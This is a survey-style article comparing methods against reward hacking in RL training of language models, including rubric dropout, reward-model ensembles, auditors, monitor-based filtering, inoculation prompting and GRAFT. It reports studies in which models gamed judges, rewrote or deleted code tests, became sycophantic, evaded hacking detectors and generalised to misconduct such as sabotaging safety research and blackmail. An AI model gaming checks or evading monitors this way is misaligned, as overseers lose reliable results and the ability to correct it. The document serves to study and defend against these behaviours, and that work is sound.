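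Not every flaw in a judge leads to hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives judges known biases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes tests with eight such biases. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

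### How Rubric Dropout works

Yang and colleagues leave the judge and the rubrics as they are and vary which criteria count. At each training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction f of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the masked reward is

R(m) = (m₁w₁s₁ + … + m_K w_K s_K) / (m₁w₁ + … + m_K w_K)

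The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading. Tests always use the full rubric.

All the responses in a GRPO group share one mask. Suppose two identical responses each meet the same four of eight criteria, and f is 50%. With separate masks, one mask might keep the four criteria that the responses meet and the other the four they fail. The first response would score 1 and the second 0, so GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other even though they are identical. With a shared mask, they always score the same. The score's denominator is also the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

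The case for dropout rests on the noise it adds. Let δ_k be the response's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict, and let u be the sum of m_k w_k δ_k, which is the response's lead over its group before GRPO rescales it. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, then

mean of u = (1 − f) × (lead under the full rubric)

variance of u = f(1 − f) × Σ (w_k δ_k)²

With a lead of 4 points and f = 0.5, if the whole lead comes from one criterion, u is either 4 or 0, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the lead comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is only 1. The factor f(1 − f) is largest at f = 0.5. Noisy signals slow learning, so dropout should slow a narrow exploit more than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this argument only as motivation, partly because it ignores GRPO's division by a standard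 deviation that also depends on the mask.

The argument also implies that dropout should delay a hack rather than prevent it, because the hack still scores higher on average. Dropout should protect least against a hack that satisfies many criteria at once, such as a template with headings, lists and a summary.

Block dropout deals with part of this problem by removing similar criteria together. If r criteria repeat one requirement and each drops out independently with probability f, they all drop out with probability f^r. Grouping them into a block raises that probability to f. For example, three of the 16 criteria for nursemaid's elbow concern its rarity after the age of 5 or 7. When a random half of the 16 drop out, all three are removed only 10% of the time. To form the blocks, Yang and colleagues convert each criterion's text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning)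 and group criteria whose embeddings are similar enough to pass a threshold. They do this once before training, and they tried only one threshold in training.

### The two-judge test and its results

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded responses to prompts outside the training set. The gold judge didn't supply the training reward because it costs at least 20 times as much per token.

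Of the two train–test pairs, the science pair is the milder OOD test. Yang and colleagues tested models trained on RubricHub's medical prompts on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts and physician-written rubrics from a separate source. They tested models trained on RubricHub's science prompts on 368 questions from ResearchQA. RubricHub had used ResearchQA as a source, and Yang and colleagues removed the questions that appeared in training. The criteria in the science test are new, but the questions are much like the training questions.

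The next table gives gold scores. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600, and the peak is the best score up to step 600.

| Model | Dropout | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8B | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
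| 4B | none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B | about 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| 4B | about 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | none | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.7B | about 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| 1.7B | about 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Late scores were higher with dropout in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all but the 1.7B model at 50% on HealthBench-Hard, which gained nothing. The gains were generally larger on ResearchQA, the test closer to training. Most settings had only one run, and a repeat of the 4B medical run at 50% scored 23.1, which erased its 3-point gain.

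Training reward differed by at most 1.5 points between runs with and without dropout. Yang and colleagues conclude that dropout does not hurt in-domain performance, but they note in their limitations appendix that they measured this only on training prompts. The scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, the judge the models had learned to exploit. Without in-distribution gold scores, we cannot calculate what fraction of dropout's protection carries over to new data.

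The main benefit of dropout is a slower decline after the peak. On HealthBench-Hard, peaks with and without dropout were within a point of each other at every model size. On ResearchQA, the unmitigated 8B model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, while the model with 50% dropout lost 16.4, about a quarter less. At step 600 the model with dropout was about 7.4 points ahead, with 5.1 from the slower decline and 2.3 from its higher peak. GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 34.7% of the criteria in the dropout run, compared with 43.4% in the unmitigated run. The 8B runs with dropout kept their advantage through two full passes over the data.

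Slower learning alone probably doesn't explain the difference. When GPT-4o-mini was wrongly crediting 40% of criteria on HealthBench-Hard, the gold score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without. When it was wrongly crediting 35% on ResearchQA, the gold score was 52.5 with dropout and 50.8 without.

Without dropout, responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to a science prompt ran to the length limit. Dropout helped most with criteria that require real content. On ResearchQA, for example, the gold judge marked 55.9% of the criteria requiring comparisons as met with 50% dropout, compared with 41.9% without dropout. Some of this gain may come from preventing runaway length, and a run with a simple length penalty would show how much.

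On the medical pair, the 8B model's late score was at least as high as the unmitigated score at every dropout fraction from 20% to 50%, but 0.5 points lower at 60%, perhaps because too few criteria remained to define a good answer. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of domain and size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point difference comes from the 4B medical model, for which Yang and colleagues compared the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

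The gold judge can also be wrong in ways that depend on the responses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model trained with judges that reason before grading produced responses that fooled the gold judge too. These responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The higher gold scores under dropout could therefore partly reflect the gold judge's preference for the style that dropout produces.

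### Reweighting or repairing the criteria

POW3R adjusts a rubric's weights during training, giving more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. These criteria carry the most information for GRPO, but they may also be the ones the model is learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues found that POW3R's late gold score on HealthBench-Hard was 27.0, which was 1.2 points below the unmitigated run's. POW3R also scored lower at every matched checkpoint and had a larger share of wrongly credited criteria (42.2% against 40.4%). Its peak was almost the same as the unmitigated run's, so it lost more afterwards.

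This is weak evidence against POW3R as published. The version tested left out the smoothing of weights over time. It also left out the balancing within categories, because RubricHub doesn't label its criteria by category. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), POW3R beat plain GRPO by 0.9 points on average criterion scores, but a method can improve the score on a rubric without making the rubric harder to exploit.

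Other methods try to make each criterion more reliable. *RAR^2* (2026) has the judge grade repeatedly and drops criteria on which its verdicts are unstable. This filters out random errors but not mistakes the judge makes every time. The paper split existing benchmarks into training and test sets, so its tests were in-distribution. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits a criterion only if the response contains supporting content specific to the prompt. It also rewards responses from which a reader can answer factual questions, which should give the model less incentive to produce empty templates.

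### Stopping at the peak

Developers can also avoid the decline by stopping training before it happens. In the Rubric Dropout results, the unmitigated run's peak score was higher than every late dropout score for the same model and test. For the 8B model, the difference was small on HealthBench-Hard (31.2 against 30.1) but large on ResearchQA (67.5 against 57.4). The comparison somewhat favours stopping, because a developer would have to choose the stopping point using separate prompts, not the test data.

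Finding the peak this way requires a gold judge throughout training, because the training judge's score keeps rising. A developer with a gold judge could also stop a dropout run at its peak, which would add 0.3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.3 on ResearchQA for the 8B model with 50% dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no gold judge and must choose the length of training in advance.

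Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The model writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in view. For each response y, they then compare the model's average log-probability per token, ℓ, with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [ℓ(y | prompt) − ℓ(y | prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Across three model sizes with the weak medical judge, stopping training when the gap was closest to zero left the panel score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping when the training reward was highest.

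This signal cannot reveal gaps in the rubric, because a model that satisfies an incomplete rubric at the expense of accuracy would still move closer to how it writes when given the rubric. No comparison with Rubric Dropout has yet used this signal in place of the gold judge. Such a comparison would show whether dropout still helps a developer who can decide when to stop training without a gold judge.

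### Ensembles of reward models

Learned reward models can be exploitable even when they look equally accurate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each of them five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source as their training data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the responses further from those the reward models were trained on.

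Averaging several reward models is a natural remedy. Suppose reward model j gives the score

r_j = r* + b + e_j

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all the models share and e_j is an error specific to one model. If the specific errors are independent with equal variance, averaging n models divides that variance by n. The shared error b is unaffected. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained language model. With unbiased reward models, a growing ensemble leads to the model that the true reward would produce, but with a shared bias it leads to the model that best fits the biased average.

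The experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues fit this account. Ensembles of five reward models beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacks survived because every member rewarded them. Training for factual consistency made summaries too short, while training for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In this work, "out of distribution" describes the responses that the reward model has to score. The tests used new prompts from the training tasks, so the results don't show how the trained language model behaves on a new kind of task.

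### Reward models that discard irrelevant information

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove the shared errors themselves. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into an internal representation S before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the input, Y is the human preference, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards representations that predict the preference. The second penalises keeping anything else about the input, such as its length if length doesn't help to predict the preference. However, if the human raters consistently preferred longer answers, length does predict Y and the method has no reason to discard it.

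Miao and colleagues also noticed that hacked responses tend to lie far from ordinary ones in this representation. They therefore subtract a penalty, called IBL, proportional to the distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for responses from the SFT model. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions in which ordinary responses vary little.

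The experiments used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. The in-distribution tests used held-out prompts from those datasets. The OOD tests used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers unsafe requests. GPT-4 compared responses from models trained with different methods. The table shows the win rate of InfoRM with IBL minus its loss rate against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, averaged over the four models.

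| Type of request | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| General help | +60 points | +41 points |
| Safety | +20 points | +25 points |

The advantage thus shrank by about a third on new general instructions and grew slightly on new safety prompts. These differences in quality may come from better learning as well as less hacking. The reward model also generalized better. Averaged over the four models, its accuracy was 2.0 points higher than the ordinary reward model's on four OOD benchmarks, but only 0.3 points higher on the two in-distribution ones. InfoRM without IBL was less consistent, and with Qwen2.5-7B it lost more often than it won against the KL baseline on both safety tests.

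Miao and colleagues also measure the share of responses that lie unusually far from the SFT responses, and propose using it as a signal to stop training early. This share stayed low under IBL, but IBL penalises that same distance, so the measure is circular, a problem that also weakened Tarek and Beheshti's medical penalty experiment. The OOD comparisons by GPT-4 are therefore better evidence for IBL.

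### Keeping training where the grader is accurate

Gradient regularisation leaves the grader unchanged and tries to keep the model where its scores are reliable. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

J − γ × ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength. If similar responses should have similar true rewards, a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error, such as a judge that gives full marks to a wrong answer because of a few extra brackets.

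The clearest results come from school mathematics with a small language model as judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% when trained without regularisation. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Unregularised training reached 72.9% when an exact answer check replaced the judge, so gradient regularisation recovered most of the accuracy lost by using the judge. On general instructions with a learned reward model, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularisation won 59.2% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 52.8% under a KL penalty.

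These tests used held-out prompts from the training datasets, so they are evidence of in-distribution protection only. The theory also assumes continuous outputs, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking if the proxy reward has a flat maximum in the wrong place, though they did not see it do so. Such a maximum may arise when the judge makes a broad error, such as rewarding every confident answer.

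### Auditing the reward model

The auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reads the reward model's internal activations, and trains against a "hacker" model that learns to earn high scores without detection. The auditor then stays fixed during ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is

r = r_RM × A^γ

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets the severity of the penalty. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

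On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the rate of gaming code tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. An ensemble of reward models reduced it to 40.6%, InfoRM to 36.1% and the auditor to 18.4%. The auditor also had the highest share of programs that passed held-out tests. The sycophancy test was OOD because its prompts came from a different source than the Anthropic dialogue data used to train the reward model. The sycophancy rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning and 67.6% after it without a mitigation. It was 49.8% with the ensemble, 43.7% with InfoRM and 36.4% with the auditor.

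The next table gives the full results of using auditors from one domain to protect training in another. Brackets show the share of the training-induced increase that the auditor removed. For length, the figure before training comes from the main Llama-2-7B experiment, whose starting rates match those in the transfer test.

| Auditor's training domain | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
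|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2% | 148 | 4.2% |
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% (94%) | 178 (85%) | 48.2% (23%) |
| Length | 42.1% (84%) | 162 (93%) | 51.6% (17%) |
| Code | 54.8% (49%) | 246 (51%) | 19.6% (73%) |
| All three | 39.2% (92%) | 165 (91%) | 21.4% (70%) |

The auditors for sycophancy and length each worked almost as well on the other's hacks as on their own. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, with detection scores of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Some of that transfer may not come from recognising hacks, because a poor detector can still reduce hacking by shrinking all rewards, which leaves the model closer to where it started.

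A KL penalty has the same effect without a detector and did about as well. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced sycophancy to 57.6%, length to 271 tokens and code gaming to 47.9%. The code auditor was only slightly better on sycophancy and length, and neither of the other auditors beat the penalty on code gaming.

The hacking itself spread more readily between these domains. Training a model only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. A developer who audits for one kind of hack may therefore need a separate auditor for code. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, and it cannot correct errors in the human preferences the reward model learned from.

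## Filtering, prompting and changes to the weights

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and change what the model learns from it, by filtering the training data, altering the prompts or controlling which weights a response can update. Several of these methods still need a detector, but they use it mainly to sort responses rather than score them.

### Dropping flagged responses

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three environments in which the small model Qwen3-4B learns to hack without prompts or fine-tuning that encourage it. In the coding environment, the model can replace the function that runs the tests. In medical chat, it earns full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it writes short biographies and can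 raise its score for detail by inventing facts. Every experiment used ten seeds. The hacking detector was either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

The researchers either penalised flagged responses or dropped them from the update. Under GRPO, a penalty of 0.75 gave each hack an advantage of −0.33 in the earlier group of two honest solutions, four hacks and two honest failures, so training made hacking less likely. If the developer drops the four hacks and calculates advantages from the other four responses, honest solutions get +1 and failures get −1, while the hacks have no direct effect. Dropping is milder than this penalty when the group contains honest solutions. Dropping is stronger on a problem that the model never solves honestly, because a penalty below 1 still leaves the hack with the highest reward.

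*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier version of the work with three seeds, tested both methods on the coding problems with a perfect detector. Hacking was about 0% when the researchers penalized hacks and 0.9% when they dropped them. Attempts to replace the test function also kept growing when they dropped the hacks. The detector flagged only wrong solutions, so a correct solution that also replaced the function presumably kept its reward.

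Real detectors did much worse in the ten-seed experiments, where models still hacked in most coding runs despite a penalty. Models can learn to escape detection during training, so a detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how much hacking it will prevent. Wong and colleagues then flagged responses at a lower threshold and used easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, with the probe, dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them. The table shows how much the improved designs reduced hacking compared with unmonitored runs.

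| Environment | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 22.4 points | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | 9 points | 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, the judge suppressed hacking completely, but the probe helped little, catching only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. Removing either the easier problems or the dropping made the biography probe slightly more effective, so not all of the improvements from coding carried over.

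These results are in-distribution because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The probes were trained on other data, so the results test whether a detector works in a new setting, but not whether the trained model behaves well in one.

Training on easier problems also reduced hacking without a detector. All the unmonitored coding runs hacked on the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only 60% hacked on an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time. This agrees with Wu and Tang's result for Phi-4-mini. Among runs that hacked, those on the easier set started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference to hacking on the test problems, so the easier set probably did more than delay hacking. The test problems were as hard as the standard set, which makes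 this a mild test of a shift in difficulty.

### Safety training on chat and behaviour on agentic tasks

Another approach is to let a model learn to hack and correct it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models on exploitable coding environments, including some from Anthropic's own training. The models learned to hack and then misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

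Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts brought the misbehaviour to zero on chat-like tests, but left up to 70% of it on some agentic tests. A developer who tested only chat would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked better: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. The success of diverse training suggests that the first attempt failed because its prompts were too narrow. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut misalignment by 75–90%. However, all these figures concern broader misconduct, and a model can stop sabotaging research but still cheat on tests.

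Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with insecure code, then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt also asked for the answer inside a code template, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with 20%. Incomplete filtering may therefore leave much of the misalignment in place where ordinary tests don't detect it.

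Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 harmless examples, a model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code template. That was still about ten times its rate without the template.

### Inoculation prompting and recontextualisation

Inoculation prompting requests the unwanted behaviour only during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, an early test of the method, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions that cheat on tests, adding to each prompt an instruction to hard-code the expected answers. Without the instruction, the resulting models mostly wrote genuine solutions. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a simpler example, in which every training response is in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompts say that the model always speaks Spanish,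 it learns to write in capitals but still answers in English.

Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the prompt leaving the model less to learn. Supervised training raises the probability of each example response. If the prompt already makes a hack likely, training changes the weights only slightly, and little of the habit carries over to ordinary prompts. In support, they found that prompts which elicited more of the behaviour before this training generally protected better against learning it, though the relationship was noisy.

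In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which responses the model tries, so a request to hack produces more hacks and fewer honest attempts. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the drawbacks. Recontextualisation, a method from Azarbal and colleagues, avoids it by having the model write its response under a prompt that discourages hacking, then training the model as if the response had answered a prompt that permits hacking.

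| Method | Prompt when writing | Prompt in the update | Prompt at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | plain | plain | plain |
| Inoculation | asks for or permits hacks | the same | plain |
| Recontextualisation | discourages hacks | permits hacks | plain |

Recontextualisation trains the model off-policy, meaning on responses it did not write under the prompt used in the update. Such training may need more specific prompts. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's on-policy reinforcement learning, while the supervised experiments needed prompts that described the particular misbehaviour. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* adds that more complex traits may need more detailed prompts. If off-policy methods do need specific prompts, they share a weakness with penalties for specific hacks, because the developer has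 to know the hack in advance.

Inoculation has other drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that its effect sometimes weakened with longer training. It can also suppress a fault without producing the right behaviour. When users stated something false in a mathematics question, the inoculated models in *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rarely corrected them. In the three-seed coding experiments of *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only "modest protection" against hacking, and results varied greatly between runs.

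### Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that inoculation, a training prompt that calls hacking acceptable, limited the spread from hacking to broader misconduct. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned on tests involving blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct. Those that learned to hack with inoculation scored close to models that never learned to hack.

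They also tried to convey the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. After it learned to hack, though, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had neither the documents nor the prompt. The documents thus made the outcome worse, and the model's stated views did not predict its behaviour after further training.

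Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, got a different result for inoculation with other open models. The prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment. But in a reply to a comment on their post, they agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation, so their result is at most weak evidence against the benefit.

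### Removing a habit or tying it to a prompt

Even if inoculation works on ordinary prompts, the model may have learned to show the unwanted trait only under certain conditions. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also stop a trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. The prompt's content cannot explain that result, so the model has apparently learned to link the trait to the prompt. This can also happen to traits the developer wants to keep. Rewording the prompt during training sometimes recovered the good traits, but often suppressed the bad ones much less.

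Evidence also suggests that the prompt's content matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared real inoculation prompts with placebo prompts on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait protected better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would not be expected if the model had simply linked the habit to the prompt. Both explanations can be partly true.

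The practical danger is that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can bring the unwanted behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name 31% of the time in the format that triggered the persona. They then inoculated it with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when roleplaying. In most runs, the persona all but disappeared without a system prompt but returned nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt. It also returned in some runs when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the persona.

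Training that more closely resembled reinforcement learning reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own responses to give false trivia answers, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if the inoculation prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's responses. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1. These differences may partly explain Anthropic's better results, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

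Two later papers suggest that the problem extends beyond one particular wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a test prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's activations are closer to those for the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in text did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially learned token as the cue, and related prompts still raised misalignment, often even when they negated the cue.

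Khalifa and colleagues' inoculated models likewise still reward hacked, but whether they did so depended on the prompt. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts begins "Your only goal is to pass the tests", which is close to what a programmer might ask an assistant. A fair test of inoculation for coding would therefore include ordinary requests that stress passing tests, as well as neutral ones.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the link between prompt and behaviour. The training prompts describe how easily the grader accepts a user's wrong answer, and the test prompt describes a stricter grader than any in training. On simple addition problems, models trained this way agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs. The rate before training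 was 47.4%, so the method mostly reduced an existing fault, and the result is little evidence of protection against hacking learned in training.

### Confining hacks to removable weights

The cue can be a set of weights instead of a prompt. Riché and colleagues first train a small set of added weights, an adapter, only on examples of the unwanted trait. They freeze it while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. In supervised experiments, the basic version of this method produced far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. It could also suppress behaviour that no prompt could elicit, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know. But it tended to lose more of the desired trait, and wide confidence intervals leave the size of its overall advantage unclear.

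GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which Ward, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trains both adapters at the same time. The original model stays frozen. One adapter, called "retain", is meant to hold what the model should keep, and the other, "forget", what it should lose. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes responses with both adapters active, and the reward stays unchanged.
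2. A detector flags some of the hacks. A flagged response updates only the forget adapter, at double strength, while every other response updates both.
3. The model also practises "anchor" tasks, usually ones without loopholes, with only the retain adapter active.

After training, the developer removes the forget adapter. GRAFT also changes the GRPO formula to subtract the mean reward of only the unflagged responses. In the group of two honest solutions, four flagged hacks and two failures, the ordinary formula gives honest solutions +0.58 and failures −1.73, so the retain adapter would receive mostly negative updates. With the new mean, honest solutions get about +1.15 and failures about −1.15, so the updates balance.

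The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, after fine-tuning on Khalifa and colleagues' data. The detector caught tests rewritten to pass automatically, but no other hack. When the researchers penalized detected hacks, the model stopped using this one and learned to delete the check that each number appears only once, which it did in about 26% of responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses used the automatic-pass hack before the researchers removed the forget adapter. Afterwards, 1.6% of responses contained a hack of any kind, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The model's solve rate on a version without loopholes was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start.

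This result is weaker evidence about missed hacks than it first appears, because the undetected types never became common during GRAFT training. The model probably had little reason to learn them, since it already earned full reward from the hack that the detector caught. The experiment shows that GRAFT avoided pushing the model towards undetected hacks, but it doesn't show that GRAFT could remove them once learned. If the model had found an undetected hack first, the result might have been much worse.

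Six toy environments test removal more directly. In one, a 135-million-parameter model answers simple questions and earns extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the detector misses "indeed". Penalising detected hacks led the model to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, penalising or filtering out detected hacks left high rates of undetected ones, while GRAFT greatly reduced both detected and undetected hacks, even where the model produced undetected hacks throughout training. However, the anchor training used the same environment with a penalty for flagged responses, so these tests combined GRAFT with the penalty method it was meant to improve on.

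Ward and colleagues also adapted the method to supervised fine-tuning of the larger Qwen3-32B on agentic coding. Half of the training examples were hacks, and the detector had labelled a random 20% of those. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told the model to subvert the task, the model trained with GRAFT never hacked. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time, as did the model before fine-tuning. Without that prompt, nearly all the methods kept the hacking rate below about 5%, but filtering out only the labelled hacks did not. The results come from one run per method. Because the labelled hacks were a random sample, they also resembled the missed ones more closely than the hacks a real detector catches would resemble those it misses.

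The reinforcement learning evidence covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks with a single response. The researchers chose environments in which penalties fail, and used simple programs rather than language-model judges as detectors. GRAFT cannot help if the model hacks so often that it never practises the real task, which happened in one version of a sorting environment. In *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a variant that needs no labelled hacks suppressed about 63% of hacking, less than methods that use labels.

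### How the methods compare on other coding tasks

Ward and colleagues also tested the Countdown-Code models on HumanEval and on LeetCode problems with loopholes, which allows a direct comparison of OOD hacking under several mitigations. In the table, hacking rates are shares of all responses, and most are sums of the published rates for each type of hack. Accuracy is the share of HumanEval solutions that passed every test.

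| Training | Hacking, HumanEval | Hacking, LeetCode | Accuracy, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% | 60.5% |
| No mitigation | 29.2% | 62.9% | 44.6% |
| Penalty | 7.4% | 39.3% | 70.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 24.8% | 61.1% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3.0% | 24.5% | 72.5% |
| GRAFT | 1.2% | 9.9% | 68.9% |
| Anchor tasks only | 0.7% | 8.8% | 75.1% |

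By the measure S introduced earlier, the penalty removed 78% of the training-induced hacking on HumanEval but only 46% on LeetCode. Inoculation removed 83% on HumanEval and 74% on LeetCode, and GRAFT removed all of it on both. The difference between the penalty and inoculation is uncertain, since each had only three seeds and their LeetCode results varied widely.

Khalifa and colleagues' penalty used a detector that caught every hack in training, and it removed at least 79% of the hacking on LeetCode. The models and hacking measures differ, but the contrast fits the idea that hacks a detector misses in training can also spread to new tasks.

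GRAFT's advantage needs a large qualification because its anchor tasks were LeetCode problems, so the LeetCode test was not wholly new to it. A model trained only on those anchor tasks hacked slightly less than GRAFT and was more accurate on both tests. That model improved only slightly at Countdown, so GRAFT is still useful if the developer needs to train on the task with the loophole. In the row without routing, the model was trained on that task with no detector to separate the updates, and its hacking rate on LeetCode was 24.5% even though the researchers still removed the forget adapter.

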